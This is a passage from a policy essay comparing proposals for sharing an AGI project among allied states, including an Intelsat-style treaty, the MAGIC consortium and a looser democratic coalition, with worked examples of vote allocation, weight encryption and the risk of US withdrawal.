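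South Korea has the strongest will to build a rival project, but it would probably do better by bargaining with the United States. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four companies, which would be a good start but would keep the country dependent on Nvidia. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, so South Korea can threaten to withhold it from the United States. According to Herald Business' *AI models now strategic assets like nuclear weapons*, Ha has called this memory a powerful card and admits that no country can develop everything alone. Japan could bargain similarly with its chipmaking materials.

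Researchers are the main thing Britain could offer or withhold. If a US takeover of Google drove researchers out of DeepMind, a British project could hire them, much as Penney brought his experience home from Los Alamos. The project would still need chips and power that Britain doesn't have.

The UAE could be the best placed country to run a stolen model but among the worst placed to train the next one. If it seized the full gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi with working chips, and found people to manage the training, it could complete a run of today's largest size in four to six months. Washington would stop supplying new chips after the seizure.

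This judgment would change if the stolen model were an AGI. The copy could do much of the research itself, so a host would no longer need many experienced researchers. A host with 200,000 H100 equivalents could run about one sixtieth as many copies as the United States could have run on all its chips at the end of 2025. The larger project should still progress faster, but for the first time the host might be able to improve its model without outside help.

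A new source of chips would also help a rival project. China can't supply many yet, but if it began exporting large numbers of good chips, a host country could replace the ones the US withheld. Slower improvement in chips would help too, because seized machines would stay useful for longer.

Political will could change fastest. The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and most partner governments responded by asking for access back. Under a permanent ban, they would have much less to lose by cooperating on a project without the United States.

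## Sharing a project with allies by treaty or shareholding

A partner state would have less reason to build a rival AGI project if it owned part of the American one. Several proposals would give allies a share from the start, so that data centers on their territory would be part of the plan. The most detailed proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first worldwide communications satellite system in the 1960s.

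### How Intelsat divided control

In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system serving only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realized they didn't have the technology.

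The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries reached an interim agreement on a shared communications satellite system in August 1964. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the members owned the satellites jointly. Each country could own its ground stations, but a committee of members had to approve a station before it could use the satellites.

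Each member's quota set its share of the costs and the votes. The first quotas were based on estimates of telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The United States therefore owed $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost, and Britain owed $16.8 million.

The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the committee hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could delay those decisions, but couldn't block them permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States.

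Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61% × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1%, which is probably a slip, because that share could have fallen just below half. A member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including its share of future costs under contracts already signed.

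The 1964 agreement was temporary, and the promise to renegotiate it was largely a concession to the Europeans, who expected to be stronger later. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, each member's investment share matched its share of actual use, and its votes depended mainly on its international traffic. But no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the board divided any excess equally among the others. With the United States entitled to 50% and 20 other governors on the board, each of the others would have gained half a percentage point.

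Important decisions now needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer pass an important decision alone, and could block one only if at least three other governors joined it. COMSAT also had to give up managing the system by 1979.

Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It later lost business to regional satellites and fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

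### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes a similar organization with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but could join only later, because having it as a founder might keep China out.

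The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments and to investors. Companies could own shares but not vote.

The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, including choosing the lab that does the work, deploying a model and releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes. According to the plan's summary, these decisions would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine), but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

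The omission could remove the limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23%, governments would hold 77% of the equity, and the United States would hold 67.5% of that (52/77). It could then make even major decisions alone, unless the company shares still counted towards the total. Allies negotiating such a treaty should insist on the rule about founders.

The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

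An even split would be hard to achieve. If the eight other founders had hosted all the compute outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, an evenly split project could still have had only 3.2 million H100 equivalents, just over a quarter of what the United States had alone. To build a bigger one, Washington would have to let many new chips go abroad. The plan would also exclude most of the foreign sites with a clear public record, because the UAE, Norway, Finland and Portugal are not among the founders.

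Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, which a 200 MW site could reach in about four months. They could buy their shares with money, services or products, and in return would receive profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. A country that stayed out but obeyed the training limit would still get a share of the profits and restricted access to models, while one that broke it would be cut off from trade in AI.

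The draft has no withdrawal clause. Under treaty law, a state generally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it, but no court could force the United States to stay.

### CERN and a single world laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states, most of them European, pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in its council. A member can leave after giving notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

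A laboratory modeled on CERN would give Norway the same vote as Germany, and the United States would probably refuse to join on those terms. In 1962 it kept the satellite negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand equal votes. CERN also has to publish its research, which an AGI project trying to protect its weights couldn't do. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model because people would use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did with satellites.

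Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite CERN as an example of countries concentrating equipment in one place, but MAGIC would also be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join by treaty, and members would forbid large training runs outside it. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same idea with a global cap on compute, so that the researchers wouldn't have to race anyone.

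MAGIC would keep its weights in one highly secure building, cut off from the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it is stable and has good relations with both the United States and China. But Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, so it might struggle to power a site of several gigawatts. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would let more countries host one but be harder to secure. MAGIC would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would build more capable models only if that worked.

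Members would have to police their own cloud companies, check each other's enforcement and restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. They would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose voting rules or a way to leave, and they deliberately don't address whether governments would agree to the ban.

Their suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, which a 200 MW site could now reach in less than three hours. They would lower it as algorithms improved. Existing data centers abroad could keep running smaller models, but they would have to become part of MAGIC to train a frontier model.

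### A coalition without a treaty

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to cooperate in a loose network instead of a formal organization. The network would include the United States, India, and US allies such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and the EU. It would have no votes and no shared model, so each lab would keep its own weights.

At home, they want governments to speed up approval for data centers that use clean power or pay for improvements to the grid. They would also charge developers to queue for a grid connection. People in the industry told them that two thirds of requests for power disappear when developers have to pay. They advise against subsidizing electricity, because a data center that gets power quickly should be profitable without help.

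They recommend that allies set up a fast track for screening investments between them, do joint safety research, and adopt common rules for testing models and reporting incidents. Washington could also give members better access to chips in return for agreed security standards. The fast track might shorten the reviews a takeover would face, but they propose it for infrastructure investment, which differs from a government buying a whole lab.

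A looser form of shareholding would leave AGI development to private companies and encourage investors in many countries to buy their shares. Governments would regulate the companies, and international agreements could reduce the risk of expropriation. Investors could leave by selling their shares. But shares would give a host country little say over the data center on its territory. Critics also object that the proposal includes no specific measure against a company that tried to seize power with its AGI.

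| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Carnegie's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others can buy in | Any country that signs the treaty | Mainly democracies |
| Votes | By equity; two thirds for major decisions | Not specified | None |
| Weights | Encrypted, with a part held by each founder | In one secure facility | With each lab |
| Compute | Half in the US, half with other founders | One neutral site, perhaps several | Spread among members |
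| What a host owes | Money or services; no large training runs without permission | Enforcement of the training ban | Faster approvals and agreed security standards |
| What a host can demand | Profits, votes, chips and access to a kill switch | A fair share of the benefits | Investment, tax revenue and better access to chips |
| Leaving | No rule | No rule | Stop cooperating |

### Votes by money and votes by compute

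If members can contribute electricity or buildings instead of money, they have to agree how many votes a data center is worth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an official American estimate that the United States produces $30 trillion a year and its allies and partners produce $35 trillion. If each country paid in proportion to its economy, the United States would have 46% of the votes. If votes depended on where the compute was located, it would have at least 87%, by the 2025 figures, excluding China.

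A smaller example with invented numbers shows which partners would gain. Five countries together raise $200 billion and supply 20 GW of compute. The last column applies the 40% limit from Intelsat's 1971 agreement, with the excess shared equally.

| | Money paid | Votes by money | Compute hosted | Votes by compute | Votes by compute with a 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $104 billion | 52% | 15 GW | 75% | 40% |
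| Japan | $40 billion | 20% | 1 GW | 5% | 13.75% |
| Germany | $36 billion | 18% | 0.6 GW | 3% | 11.75% |
| UAE | $12 billion | 6% | 2 GW | 10% | 18.75% |
| Norway | $8 billion | 4% | 1.4 GW | 7% | 15.75% |

Allocating votes by compute instead of money gives the two hosts, the UAE and Norway, more votes, and Japan and Germany fewer. But if a major decision needs two thirds, the hosts' extra votes can't change the outcome, because the United States has 75% and can pass anything alone. Allocating votes by money doesn't help the hosts either. The United States then needs Japan or Germany to reach two thirds, because the UAE and Norway together would bring it only to 62%.

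The 40% limit on the United States' share of the vote gives the hosts influence. The United States needs at least two partners to pass a decision, and Japan and Germany together aren't quite enough. Without the UAE or Norway, it could fall one vote short. The United States keeps its veto, since the other four countries have only 60% of the vote between them.

The treaty would also have to specify which country counts as supplying the compute. In Narvik, for example, Norway hosts the compute, but the chip owner is British and the customer is American. If votes went to the customer's country, a treaty meant to reward hosts would mostly reward the United States.

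### Whether allies would slow the project or leak its secrets

Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, because it could let competitors catch up. Intelsat's history is somewhat reassuring, since the interim agreement came two years after the act of Congress and the committee made most decisions unanimously. The United States saved time by negotiating with few countries and leaving the hardest questions for later.

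Two years is a long time in AI, though, and allies could bargain harder than the Europeans did in 1964 because the US depends on them for chipmaking. Forethought proposes offsetting the delay by making the project's training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. At the recent growth rate of the largest runs, a threefold increase takes eight to ten months, and a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The project could lose that much time in meetings and still be as far along as a private lab would have been.

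Leaks may be harder to prevent than delays. In a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader argued that stopping the technology from spreading would be hard, "if not impossible", in a multilateral project, and that this alone might make one undesirable. Intelsat deliberately shared much of its technology by letting members use inventions made under its contracts without paying royalties. An AGI project that shared its training methods in the same way would give them to every member.

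Forethought would give full technical access only to a few founders. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly want many countries to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most advanced research. They would divide the scientists into separate groups, monitor their private lives and forbid them to join similar projects later.

Splitting the encrypted weights would protect stored copies, because a thief would need the parts held by six governments, but it would not protect copies in use. The project would also have more buildings to protect than a purely American one, because half its compute would be spread across as many as eight countries. It could reduce the risk by running its best model in only one or two of those buildings, but the other host countries might then question the benefit of taking part.

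### What to do about the Gulf

Anyone designing a sharing plan has to decide whether autocracies can join. Forethought wants democracies to govern the project, arguing that each member would demand protection against the others and that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. The UAE could join later and buy shares and votes, but it couldn't host any of the project's data centers. The campus in Abu Dhabi would then need another use, and the UAE would have to accept limits on what anyone trained there.

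Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor working with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily. They worry about those states' ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, and a 5 GW campus running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours.

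MAGIC would admit autocracies, including China, because a worldwide ban can't work without them. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on secrecy inside the facility to stop members from misusing what it builds. Secrecy may not be enough, but excluding wealthy states also has a drawback, since they can find other partners. France and the UAE, neither of which would be a founder under Forethought's plan, are already planning a joint data center project worth more than $30 billion.

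### Whether Washington would stay

The United States would be most tempted to leave once the project had built AGI. By then the country would have less need for foreign money or researchers, and it could gain an enormous advantage by keeping the system to itself. Allies will also remember that Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research in 1946.

Forethought's treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. In 1964 the Europeans could accept poor terms because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. After AGI the lead might grow, which would leave the allies negotiating the permanent terms when they were weakest. They would do better to settle the important terms before the project began.

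Forethought replies that the United States would have good reasons to join and stay. It would largely control a monopoly on AGI, share the cost, and be first in line for chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets to American AI. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close. In its study of Intelsat, Forethought also acknowledges that the threat to withhold machines would lose much of its force once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI.

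The encryption and kill switches are there in case these incentives fail. If the United States left, it couldn't decrypt the stored weights alone, but the eight remaining founders could, since decryption would take only six of them. American officials might still copy unencrypted weights from machines running in the United States. Each side would then have the model and about half the compute, and the United States would have created a rival project by leaving. Each side could also try to shut down the other's data centers with the kill switches, but the switches would work only until somebody disconnected them.
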